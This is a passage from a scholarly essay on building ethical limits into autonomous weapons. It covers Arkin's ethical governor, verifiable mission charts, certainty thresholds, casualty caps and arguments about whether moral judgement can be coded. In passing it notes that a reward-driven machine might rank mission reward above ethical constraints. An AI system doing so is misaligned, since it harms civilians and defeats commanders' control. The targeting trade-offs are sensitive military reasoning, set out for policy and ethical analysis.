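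Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks existing law already supplies the standard, and he sees no need for machines with anything like human moral thought. In his view, armed forces should require machines that work reliably, safely and within international law, and should do without them until engineers can build them. The commander would then give the machine a mission and a list of things it may never do, and most of the commander's value judgements would not be encoded in it.

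### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in 2009. The US Army Research Office funded the work. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls an armed robot and the parts that move and shoot, and does not look for targets itself. When the control software issues a command to fire, the governor either passes it on or blocks it and reports which rule prevented it.

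The governor stores its rules as logical constraints. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation, and comes with a plain description, its legal source and a condition that a computer can check. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Those from a mission's rules of engagement go into a temporary store.

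Before the robot may fire, the governor goes through these steps:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for it.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition may apply. If one does, the robot holds fire, reports and plans again. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
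4. At least one active obligation must call for lethal force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the robot carries on with its mission without firing.
5. The governor chooses a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable. If it finds none, the robot does not attack.

In the last step, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would neutralise the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition. From the rest it selects the one with the least "carnage", calculated from damage to buildings and from civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. It then checks that position against a table that rates the military need for a target from 1 to 5 and allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the position would do more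 harm than the table allows, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon.

Arkin's team tried this in a simulator, with a drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though a strike from there might have killed the people in the taxi.

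These runs show that the software applied its rules as written, but not that a robot could recognise a funeral, because the design assumes that its sensors can distinguish combatants from civilians and give a confidence level. The team also used hypothetical weapon data and hypothetical values in the damage table. Arkin has since conceded that telling targets apart is "no simple task", but he expects that robots may eventually do it better than people and so reduce civilian casualties. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the governor.

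The taxi example shows how much weighing the governor still does. To add damaged buildings to dead civilians, it needs an exchange rate between them. The governor also stops at the first weapon that passes. In the team's made-up data, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and the Hellfire missile only within 20 feet. The missile might well have spared the taxi, but it came later in the search because it is 20 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb. The search ended at the bomb, before reaching the missile. Whoever wrote the search order made a value judgement, just as they would in setting a weight, by putting effectiveness first as long as the harm stays within the table's limits.

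An operator may also be able to override a constraint. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" for autonomous systems and discusses what overrides would involve. A limit that operators can override constrains the machine but not the people using it. Allowing overrides may be sensible, but it weakens the claim that no gain can justify a forbidden act.

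### Missions as checkable steps

The governor intervenes when the robot is about to shoot. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School instead put the limits into the mission plan, where people can examine them before launch. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes three levels of control, based on how a warship works: junior crew carry out simple commands such as a rudder order, others direct tasks such as searching an area, and the captain decides what the ship should do next. The researchers place most ethical limits at the captain's level.

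A mission in this scheme is a chart of goals, each with three possible exits. If the vehicle succeeds, it goes on to the next goal. If it fails beyond recovery, it may abort the mission. If it recognises that pursuing the goal would break an ethical constraint, it takes the third exit. This exit often leads to a different goal than an ordinary failure would, and it can require the vehicle to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

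*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) gives a peaceful example. A drone or uncrewed boat launches, goes straight to the sailor's best known location and searches if the position is uncertain. It halts and prepares for recovery when the operation is complete, or halts and waits for orders if an unexpected problem arises. A chart like this has a limited number of steps and exits, so operators can test it exhaustively before the mission, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS AUV Workbench*. Earlier versions restricted loops because they made proofs difficult. Newer versions allow loops if a time limit guarantees that the mission ends.

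The researchers also translate the chart into a formal language so that software can check whether the vehicles can carry out the goals and whether any route through the mission has a vehicle breaking a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over machines that choose by numerical rewards. Such a machine might rank the reward for a mission goal above ethical behaviour, especially if it learned its rewards from data, and they think it is harder to prove that it will behave correctly. They acknowledge that other researchers have made progress on reward-based planners that keep to fixed ethical principles.

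The testing has gone further than Arkin's in some respects. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report for the missile maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) applied a three-step method to four naval scenarios. They wrote the orders in a form that both people and machines can read, checked their logic, and refined them for simulation, repeating these steps until the orders were ready. The mission language was developed through years of experiments, including sea trials with two underwater vehicles. For the ethical constraints, these publications describe only logical checks and simulations.

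The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* states the aim as confidence that systems "will not do what they are forbidden to do". The proofs support a narrower claim, because the mission model records that a given vehicle can identify a given constraint but not what an imminent breach looks like. Suppose a boat may not fire on fishing vessels, and its designers have recorded that it can recognise them. The software can then prove that the mission never breaks the constraint. But if the boat misclassifies a trawler with its nets stowed as a patrol craft, it may sink the trawler without there being any error in the proof.

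Such a proof is still useful because it can catch a plan with no exit for a constraint, and a commander can follow the chart without knowing any mathematics. The remaining doubt is then about the sensors, which are also a problem for a machine that runs on a utility function.

### Gaps and conflicts between rules

Elands and colleagues objected to relying on rules because rules leave gaps and sometimes conflict. The usual reply about gaps is that a machine can refrain from acting when no rule applies. Arkin's robot does not fire unless an obligation requires it to, and the boat in the rescue mission halts when something unexpected happens. A missing obligation then means a missed opportunity, which most commanders would prefer to a wrongful death. But this default does not protect against a missing prohibition. If the list of protected places omits schools, an order to attack convoys will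 apply to a convoy outside a school, and only the casualty estimate might stop the attack. Refraining can also be the worst choice. A ship that holds fire because an incoming missile fits none of its categories may lose its crew.

Hard limits conflict less often than the objection implies. Prohibitions cannot conflict with one another if the machine can always hold fire, because holding fire obeys all of them. A conflict arises only when the machine also has a duty to act, and Arkin's governor resolves it by ranking every prohibition above every obligation. For example, a commander must protect refugees from small armed drones without shooting down drones above people's heads. Under the governor's ordering, her defences would hold fire over the crowd, even if a hit would probably save more refugees than the wreckage would kill. The result is predictable, but someone still had to make the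 trade-off by deciding that any breach of the prohibition is worse than any failure to protect. Brutzman and colleagues leave such choices to the mission plan, which they assume has already resolved competing ethical priorities.

The red lines that Elands and colleagues would allow around a goal function, such as the rules of engagement, offer a compromise. The machine would choose the action with the highest expected utility among those that break no limit:

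maximise EU(a), subject to a ∈ P

Here P is the set of permitted actions. Elands and colleagues accept that the machine may then score lower, but they expect people to trust it more and understand its behaviour more quickly. The compromise meets both objections better than rules alone do. The weights handle situations that no rule covers and settle most conflicts, while the red lines protect a few things from being outweighed. The compromise also narrows the disagreement between the two schools, who can then argue about which matters belong to P and which to the weights.

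### Forbidden acts and uncertain facts

A machine can obey a ban on killing civilians only as well as it can tell who is a civilian, and it will seldom be certain. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) presents a general version of this problem. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but killing a deliberate attacker is not, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier is acting deliberately before shooting him?

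Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute ban under uncertainty and thinks they all fail. The first is to forbid an act if there is any chance that it belongs to the banned kind. Since nearly every shot has some chance of killing an innocent person, a machine that followed this rule would hardly ever fire. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to be wrong, but then the ban would almost never apply. The third is to forbid an act once the probability that it is wrong passes a threshold, for example 5 percent.

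Weapons designers who replace weights with hard limits can hardly avoid using a numerical threshold for certainty instead. In Arkin's governor, people set this threshold before each mission for each class of target. A commander who changes it from 95 to 90 percent changes how many civilians the robot is likely to kill, even though every prohibition on its list stays the same.

Thresholds also give odd results when risks add up. Suppose a machine is forbidden to make an attack with more than a 5 percent chance of killing a civilian, and two independent strikes each carry a 4 percent chance. The machine may carry out either strike, but the chance that at least one of them kills a civilian is about 7.8 percent, so if the threshold applies to the pair, it is forbidden to carry out both. Over twenty such strikes, the chance rises to 56 percent.

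Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, points out that the verdict seems to depend on whether someone describes the acts one by one or together. A programmer therefore has to choose whether the 5 percent limit applies to a missile, a salvo, a night's operations or the whole war. If it applies to each missile, a large force will almost certainly kill civilians while obeying the limit every time. If it applies to the war, the machine will soon have to stop shooting. Huemer makes the same point about courts. Even a system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk will punish innocent people if it holds millions of trials.

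One way around this problem is to apply the ban to intentions instead of results. Many people think that a pilot must never aim to kill civilians, but may sometimes bomb a military target knowing that civilians nearby may die. A pilot can be fairly sure of what he intends even when he is unsure what his bomb will do. The nearest equivalent for a machine is a ban on aiming at anything it has labelled a civilian, which it can obey with complete certainty. But the machine still needs a threshold for how likely someone must be to be a civilian before it applies that label. Huemer raises the same difficulty about people, since someone who deliberately harms a person still needs to know how likely that person is to be innocent.

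*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi et al., 2008) defends the threshold against Jackson and Smith by basing it on the objections each person is entitled to make. If the threshold protects each person separately, a risk to someone in one village does not add to a risk to someone in the next. A thousand strikes could then all be permissible, as long as no individual faced more than the permitted risk.

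Huemer tests this kind of rule with three ways of ending a war, each of which would save many more people than it would kill. He sets the permitted risk to any one innocent person at 10 percent.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1 percent | about 0.1 |
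| Bomb 500 people who have a 10 percent chance of all being non-combatants | 10 percent | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million people each, chosen at random | 10 percent | 1,000,000 |

The limit on individual risk forbids the first tactic and allows the other two. No army would program a machine with this limit alone, and a ban on attacking cities would exclude the third tactic. But a machine that treated the individual limit as sufficient could still make smaller errors of the same kind, by preferring attacks that spread their danger over many people. It therefore also needs a limit on total expected harm.

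In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) offers a more principled way to choose the threshold. If a safe option is at least as likely as a risky one to reach every level of moral quality, and more likely to reach some level, there seems to be no reason to choose the risky one. In the simplest cases, where fulfilling an absolute duty ranks above everything else and violating it ranks below everything else, this condition is met once the chance of a violation reaches 50 percent. His example is a man who cannot remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house on the day of a big game. A 50 percent threshold may suit that case, but few commanders or lawyers would accept a missile that could be fired at a 49 percent chance of killing an innocent person. The argument gives a reason to have a threshold but does not provide one that armed forces could use.

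Lee-Stronach proves that no theory which judges each risky act entirely by itself can meet four reasonable demands: give a verdict on every act, allow some risks, forbid some others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Lee-Stronach argues that other kinds of absolutism can meet these demands, though they need unorthodox ways of dealing with risk. One kind forbids an act if it does worse than the available alternatives on the things that matter most. For example, a weapon might refuse any attack if another would achieve as much with less danger to civilians. This limit is useful and close to the legal duty to take precautions, but people could no longer check it by reading the rule, because its effect would depend on which alternatives the machine had found.

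Huemer's own remedy is to give up absolute bans. If an act that is certain to break a rule has a weight W counted against it, then an act with probability p of breaking the rule has p × W counted against it. A serious enough wrong can have a W so large that only extreme gains outweigh it. This is the expected-utility calculation that advocates of weights recommend. Tarsney replies that such a theory loses most of what made absolute duties distinctive.

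An arbitrary threshold is a serious problem for a moral theory, but it matters less for a military order, since laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easy to announce and enforce, even though driving at 51 is not morally different. The way risks add up across strikes is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how many people will die. If a force plans 1,000 strikes, each with a 4 percent risk of killing a civilian, it should expect about 40 of them to do so. Whoever approves the threshold should see that figure beforehand.

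### The price implied by a cap

Some limits count harm instead of forbidding a kind of act. A commander might allow no more than two expected civilian deaths in a mission, and armed forces have used casualty thresholds of roughly this sort. Since nobody has to say what a life is worth, a cap seems to avoid the most unpleasant part of a utility function. It implies a price all the same. In this invented example, staff calculate the best mission score that the machine can achieve under various caps:

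| Cap on expected civilian deaths | Best mission score | Gain from allowing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 300 | 40 |
| 3 | 340 | 20 |
| 4 | 360 | |

If the commander keeps the cap at two, she gives up 40 points that a third expected death would have gained. Economists call this the shadow price of the cap, meaning the improvement in the best result that would come from loosening a limit by one unit. If V(c) is the best score under a cap of c, the shadow price here is

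V(3) − V(2) = 340 − 300 = 40

A machine with no cap would choose the same plan if it subtracted, say, 50 points for each expected death. The plans in the table would then score 190, 200, 190 and 160, and the one with two expected deaths would rank first. Any weight between 40 and 60 would give the same result. An observer who saw only this mission could not tell whether the machine had a cap or a weight.

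The difference between caps and weights shows over several missions. Suppose that on another mission, also capped at two expected deaths, a third would raise the best score from 300 to 700. The shadow price of a death there is 400 points, ten times that on the first mission. If the commander lowered the first cap to one and raised the second to three, the expected deaths would still total four, but the combined score would rise from 600 to 940. This is a strong argument for weights, since giving a death the same weight on both missions would have produced the better arrangement. A commander can also use this reasoning to save lives, by finding the missions where a tighter cap would lower the score least.

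Defenders of caps can answer that a shadow price need not be anyone's valuation. A commander may set a cap of two deaths because her government or an ally insists on it, without having judged that a death is worth 40 points. The figure is what one mission would gain if the cap allowed one more death, and it falls to zero if the best plan would kill nobody anyway. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but the cap can still reduce what the mission achieves. Her staff can calculate that loss and show it to her before the mission, and she might then change the cap.

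A better defence of hard limits is that, unlike weights, they bound the expected harm even when someone has misjudged a target's value. At 50 points per death, a machine will accept up to 200 expected deaths to destroy a target worth 10,000 points, even if someone has overvalued the target or typed an extra zero. A cap of two expected deaths rules out any attack expected to kill more people than that, whatever value the target has been given. The commander loses some military advantage when the target really is worth that much, but she knows the highest expected death toll she has authorised.

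A cap also does nothing to discourage harm below it. A machine with a cap of two expected civilian deaths and no weight on them would choose a plan that scores 300 and has two expected deaths over one that scores 299 and has none. This is a legal problem as well as a moral one, because under the rule of proportionality even two deaths may be excessive if the target is a single truck. Arkin's table solves part of the problem by allowing less harm for less important targets, and combining a weight with a cap would solve more of it. The weight would make the machine avoid harm when it could do so with little loss to the mission, and the cap would rule out plans that exceed the limit, however large their expected gains.

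Even then, the cap applies to expected deaths. A 1 percent chance of killing 200 people also comes to two expected deaths, so the cap would allow a strike on a building that is probably empty but may be a crowded shelter. To rule out that strike, the commander would need a further limit, such as no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing more than ten people. She would have to choose both numbers before the mission too.

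## The case that the judgement cannot be fully stated beforehand

Weights, limits, thresholds and caps all require a commander to settle some question of value before the mission, and critics of all these schemes doubt that she can settle enough of them. An economist may object that thinking a situation through takes effort, most of which is wasted because most situations never arise. A philosopher may object that nobody can write moral judgement down completely, however long they try. A lawyer may object that the rule of proportionality requires an assessment that no formula can provide. These objections need separate answers. A larger staff would make it easier to think ahead, but would not help if moral judgement cannot be written down completely. The legal objection could fail even if the philosophical one succeeds, because a commander can obey the law without judging perfectly.

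### The cost of thinking ahead

Textbooks on decision theory usually take the utility function as given. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, ask how anyone comes to know it. They use "prediction" to mean information about which state of the world holds, and "judgement" to mean the work of finding out what an action is worth in a given state. In their example, a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment needs to predict whether the payment is fraudulent. It also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. They treat the second question as a separate problem, which takes human time and effort.

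Their basic model has a safe action with a known payoff S and a risky action that pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The decision-maker does not know which of these the risky action pays in a given state, only that the chance of R is v. On average the risky action is no better than the safe one, so someone who has not thought about it plays safe. Thinking takes time. In each period there is a probability λ that she works out the answer, and each period of delay multiplies whatever she eventually gets by a factor δ, which is less than one. If she already knows the state, thinking about it is worth

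λ̂ × (vR + (1 − v)S), where λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

The expression in brackets is the value she would get if she could judge instantly, which is R when the risky action is right and S otherwise. The factor λ̂ is the share of that value left after the delay. If the product is more than S, she should think before acting. Otherwise, she should take the safe action at once.

In an invented example, holding fire is worth 20 points, a good shot 100 and a bad shot −100, and 40 percent of possible shots are good. Firing without thinking averages −20 points, while instant judgement would be worth 52. Suppose an officer has a 50 percent chance of settling the question in each minute, and each minute of delay removes 10 percent of the remaining value. Then λ̂ is 0.91, and thinking is worth about 47 points (0.91 × 52). If a missile is coming in, and she has a 10 percent chance of settling the question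 in each second while each second of delay removes 90 percent of the remaining value, λ̂ falls to 0.11. Thinking is then worth less than 6 points, so she does better to hold fire at once. In economic terms, the argument from machine speed is that when delay destroys value this quickly, judgement has to be made beforehand if it is to be made at all.

But judging beforehand has a cost of its own. Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone who waits for a prediction can spend all her thought on the state that has actually arisen, whereas someone who thinks first may waste it on states that never do. A simpler sum, which charges for effort instead of delay, shows how much depends on the number of states. Suppose a mission will run into one of N equally likely situations. Acting rightly in it gains 5 points over a default action, and thinking one situation through costs 0.01 points. The expected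 return on thinking about any one situation in advance is then

5 / N

Thinking in advance is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 500 situations. With 1,000, the return is 0.005, half of the 0.01 that thinking through one situation takes, and with 100 it is 0.05, five times as much. A person who had time to wait until the situation arose would think only once, using 0.01 to gain 5, however many situations there were.

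Thinking about a situation in advance brings a higher return if a force uses the same judgements repeatedly. Over ten missions, each of the 1,000 situations has ten chances to arise, and the return on thinking about it rises to 0.05. Agrawal and colleagues' basic model leaves out this reuse, because it assumes that a person's conclusions apply to only one decision. If a wrong decision near a hospital would lose 50 points instead of 5, that situation also deserves advance thought, even at odds of one in a thousand. The objection that advance thought takes more effort than it is worth is therefore weak for a battery that meets much the same attack every night, and stronger for a single raid on an unfamiliar city.

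Agrawal and colleagues speculate that decisions could be divided between machines and people according to how often each state occurs. Machines handle common states, because someone already knows the best action in each. They also handle the rarest states, which they cannot tell apart, because the best anyone can do there is a default action that a machine can carry out. People handle the states in between, as long as a reliable prediction identifies which one has arisen. On a warship, the crew might program the response to a fast missile low over the sea and set a standing default for radar returns that nobody can interpret, but decide for themselves how to respond to a slow drone approaching through a fishing fleet. The boundary can move, because the decisions people make in the middle cases can be studied and later programmed.

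In war, a default may be dangerous under this arrangement, since doing nothing can lose the ship. The middle cases may also arrive too fast for anyone to handle.

Agrawal and colleagues compare programming with writing contracts. The economist Jean Tirole observed that a contingency can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. Two firms could easily anticipate a rise in the price of oil, but they may sign a contract that ignores it, because thinking of everything takes more effort than it is worth and they can renegotiate afterwards. A commander who assigns a value to sinking an enemy carrier without considering that the enemy might tow it home makes a similarly reasonable omission, but a machine that acts in seconds leaves no time to renegotiate. Herbert Simon argued in 1951 that an employment contract often cannot specify what to do in each circumstance, so it instead settles who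 may decide. A statement of commander's intent works in much the same way.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay on war

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, apply this economic argument to armed forces. They call defining the utility function "the consummate act of judgment", meaning the setting of an operation's objectives and limits. DeWees and colleagues would also leave this to people. The disagreement is about how often people must supply the values. If someone can define precisely when each action is right, one judgement covers many cases, and authority becomes concentrated at the top. If not, somebody has to make a new judgement each time the machine makes a prediction, and authority spreads down the ranks.

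Medicine offers both patterns. Some diagnoses lead to an obvious treatment, so an AI developer could write the treatment into the software. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies widely, partly because patients need different things, and there a doctor has to look at the prediction and decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work along the same lines, according to how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

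| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies its target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Only the bottom row supports the claim that judgement cannot be stated beforehand. Targeting errors are in the top row because they come from poor data, not wrong values. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military operations to combine poor data with difficult judgement more often than not, and they conclude that AI will make human judgement more important in war. They argue from history and economics, and do not count how many military tasks belong in each box. An air-defence battery might spend most of a war in the top row.

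Goldfarb and Lindsay's most original point is that an enemy can choose which situations arise, whereas the economic model gives them fixed probabilities. They predict that an enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well will change the problem, for instance by responding to more efficient targeting with "more controversial and morally fraught targets". Suppose a commander decides that ambulances carrying ammunition are too rare to be worth thinking about. If the enemy learns how her machines treat ambulances, it may start using them every day, so that a one-in-a-thousand case becomes the usual one. It would be sensible for her to think in advance about the cases an enemy would most like to exploit, but the enemy moves second and can keep looking for one she has missed.

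Goldfarb and Lindsay propose more capable people near the front. They recall the American general Charles Krulak's "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions can have political consequences. Such a corporal would now also need to see a machine's predictions, assess the data behind them and reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. This is a serious alternative to preset values when there are minutes or hours to spare, but it offers little to a crew with nine seconds.

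Goldfarb and Lindsay's later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), keeps the conclusion and stresses that war may supply neither the good data nor the clear judgement that AI depends on. In remarks published by Georgia Tech, Lindsay noted that armies had automated action and data collection and were now automating prediction. He left open whether judgement would follow or whether some parts of it could not be automated.

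### Weights for situations nobody listed

Supporters of utility functions can answer that their proposal doesn't require thinking through every situation. A commander assigns weights to the things she cares about, and the function then uses those weights to score combinations of them that nobody has imagined.

The saving can be enormous. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, twenty weights cost 0.2 points at 0.01 points of effort per number, far less than the 5 points that a right action gains. The saving shrinks if some facts change the importance of others. A man with a rifle counts as a threat, for example, but not if he is holding it above his head to surrender. A function can include such a pair of facts as an item with its own weight, and the number of possible items grows quickly:

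| What the commander judges in advance | Numbers needed | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 facts separately | 20 | 0.20 |
| Every pair of facts as well | 210 | 2.10 |
| Every group of three as well | 1,350 | 13.50 |
| Every possible situation | 1,048,576 | about 10,486 |

A gain of 5 points justifies judging the separate facts and the pairs, but not all the groups of three. In practice most combinations would not matter, and a commander could skip them if she knew which ones they were. The reply from weights is therefore strong for tasks in which a few things matter independently, but weaker for a street search, where almost any detail can change the meaning of another.

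The reply is that the list of facts may itself be incomplete. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models this with hidden attributes, features of a situation that nobody could describe in advance but that a person may notice when they arise. A hidden opportunity makes the risky action better than it looks, and a hidden cost makes it worse.

Suppose that holding fire scores 0, striking a real target scores 60 and striking a false one scores −100. Real and false targets are equally common. Each real target has a 10 percent chance of a hidden opportunity that adds 80 points and a 10 percent chance of a hidden cost that subtracts 80.

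Without any information about the target, a strike averages −20 points, so the machine holds fire. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't change that decision, but a hidden opportunity raises the average to 20 points and makes the strike worthwhile. If the machine has sensors that reliably confirm real targets, it strikes every confirmed target. A hidden opportunity then no longer affects the decision, but a hidden cost lowers the score from 60 to −20, so a person who notices one should stop the strike.

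Agrawal and colleagues prove that as prediction improves, it becomes less useful to have people look for hidden reasons to act and more useful to have them look for hidden reasons not to. If the result also holds in war, better sensors make it more valuable to have someone who can see that the trucks arriving at a confirmed command post belong to a wedding party, but nobody is there to see this when the system acts at machine speed.

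People could also miss it while formally in charge. In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues suppose that a person who monitors more kinds of decision judges each less well. She then does best to monitor only the kinds where hidden attributes matter most and leave the rest to the machine, even some where her input would have improved the result. If high-stakes cases become more common, she should monitor even fewer kinds and leave more of them to the machine.

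A machine could learn to notice hidden attributes if it had enough examples, and its developers gain one each time a person stops a strike because of something she noticed. Agrawal and colleagues see two limits to this kind of learning. A machine may never observe enough examples of rare events, and people may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them. Armed forces could add examples from exercises and simulations, but only of harms that someone had thought to include. Developers have since made much more use of human choices as training data, which weakens the economists' assumption that only people can supply judgement, but examples from real wars are still scarce.

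### Whether moral judgement has a code

Everything so far treats complete foresight as expensive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think it is impossible. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. A critical discussion of their work, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their first argument in three lines:

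1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues spend most of their effort on the second line of argument. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that no set of rules, however subtle, captures what virtue requires, because cases will arise in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further, denying that moral judgement rests on general principles at all, a view known as particularism. Purves and colleagues also cite writers who accept moral principles. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that human affairs are so complex that every rule of conduct has exceptions, and several later theorists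 hold that people need judgement even to see which principle applies. A reader can therefore accept this argument without being a particularist.

The first line of argument has less support. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, who argued that the separate instructions a computer follows cannot reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

A weight is a general principle too, since it makes a fact count by the same amount in every case. Particularists deny that any fact counts so uniformly. A car's speed as it approaches a checkpoint usually counts in favour of stopping it by force, but if the driver is rushing a wounded child to hospital, the same speed is a reason to let the car through. A designer could respond by adding a joint weight for speed and a wounded passenger. If a finite number of such additions were enough, the philosophical argument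 would reduce to the economic one, and a large enough staff could finish the job. Particularists therefore have to claim that no finite list would be enough. That claim is hard to refute, because designers can add any exception that someone describes, and particularists can always expect another. For the same reason, a commander can learn little from it about how often the exceptions will occur or how bad they will be.

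Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first line of argument, on the grounds that a programmer does not have to write down moral principles if the machine can infer its own from a large set of sample cases. This was a modest hope in 2015 and is now ordinary practice, since nobody writes out the principles by which a language model answers a moral question. Dreyfus's picture of a machine that follows a list of explicit instructions no longer fits the leading systems. But this reply gives up much of what made a utility function attractive, which was that the commander was supposed to read the weights, test them against her own view and sign them. She cannot check a learned model's principles that way if it handles context because they are not written anywhere.

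An easier reply for supporters of preset values is that the commander exercises the moral judgement, and the machine only has to choose roughly as she would. An approximation may be good enough, even if McDowell is right that it will sometimes fail. Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes, such as failing to notice a civilian, from moral mistakes about what matters and practical mistakes such as firing too late. They concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people.

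Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this reply with hypothetical numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks a morally wrong target 20 percent of the time. A machine with no grasp of moral reasons picks one 5 percent of the time. Over 100 engagements, sending the soldier means 15 more wrongful attacks, so the people who could be attacked would have good reason to prefer the machine. The conclusion depends on the error rates, which nobody has measured for comparable tasks, and on the kinds of error, since five attacks on surrendering troops could be worse than twenty on trucks that turned out to be empty.

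Real soldiers often lack the sound judgement that the example gives them. Heller (2023) discusses negative emotions and social biases as separate weaknesses of human decisions, and asks how far people can be rid of bias. Agrawal and colleagues note that they model human judgement as accurate, which psychologists have shown it is not. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further than most, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require machines to formulate, administer and enforce law, and by implication the law of war. On this view, officers' freedom to judge each case by its particulars is partly a defect, because they use it differently.

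Comparing average error rates doesn't show whether many errors will happen together. Soldiers who misjudge a scene usually do so in different ways, and one may correct another. A flaw in a utility function is present in every machine that uses it, so all of them will act on it at the same time. A force could reduce this danger by introducing a function gradually and reviewing the first engagements, if the enemy gives it time.

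### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument from Purves and colleagues would stand even if a machine never chose a wrong target. They hold that people who fight should do so for the right reasons. To act for a reason, someone must take a fact to count in favour of the act, which requires something like a belief or a felt concern. They argue that machines have neither, so a weapon that spares a child does so because of a calculation and cannot treat the child's life as a reason.

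Purves and colleagues support this with imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who understands the rules of war and follows them perfectly but is unmoved by any moral reason. Another is a racist who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if a better-motivated soldier would have fired the same shots. Armies cannot keep out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues see a great difference between failing to screen out a few and deciding to deploy them in large numbers. They think a force that relies on autonomous weapons does something close to deploying them in large numbers.

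Purves and colleagues argue that the lack of right reasons counts strongly against using such weapons for life-and-death decisions. They do not call for an absolute ban, because this objection could be outweighed if the machines behaved significantly better than soldiers. They accept that the objection applies to an intelligent landmine, which selects whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary one, which selects nobody. This is awkward because the ordinary mine also kills children. They answer that the objection is only one consideration, and that the intelligent mine's ability to spare civilians counts in its favour.

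This makes the argument hard to apply, since it does not indicate how many lives acting for the right reasons is worth. A villager has a much stronger interest in surviving an attack than in the motives of whoever spares him. The imagined soldiers may also trouble people because a real sociopath or racist cannot be trusted to keep obeying the rules. A machine with fixed weights raises that worry less, although it raises others.

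A supporter of preset values can add that the right reasons are found in the commander who chose the weights. If she penalised civilian deaths because she cares about civilians, her concern is part of why the machine holds its fire. How far her concern extends to strikes she never imagined depends on whether a decision made beforehand is still her own. The argument about right reasons would apply equally to a machine with a complete and perfect statement of her values, so it is not really about stating values in advance.

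### Whether a formula can settle proportionality

The law of war does not require anyone to be virtuous. Gillard (2018) describes a proportionality assessment as a series of steps. The planner identifies the harm he could reasonably foresee the attack causing, gives it "a value or weight", and balances it against the value or weight of the military advantage. Lawyers therefore already use the vocabulary of a utility function, though they rarely assign numbers.

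Zając, a philosopher who reviews ways for autonomous weapons to comply with the principle of proportionality, separates three tasks: estimating collateral damage, assessing military advantage, and judging whether the damage is excessive compared with the advantage. Software already helps to estimate the damage. The dispute is about the other two tasks.

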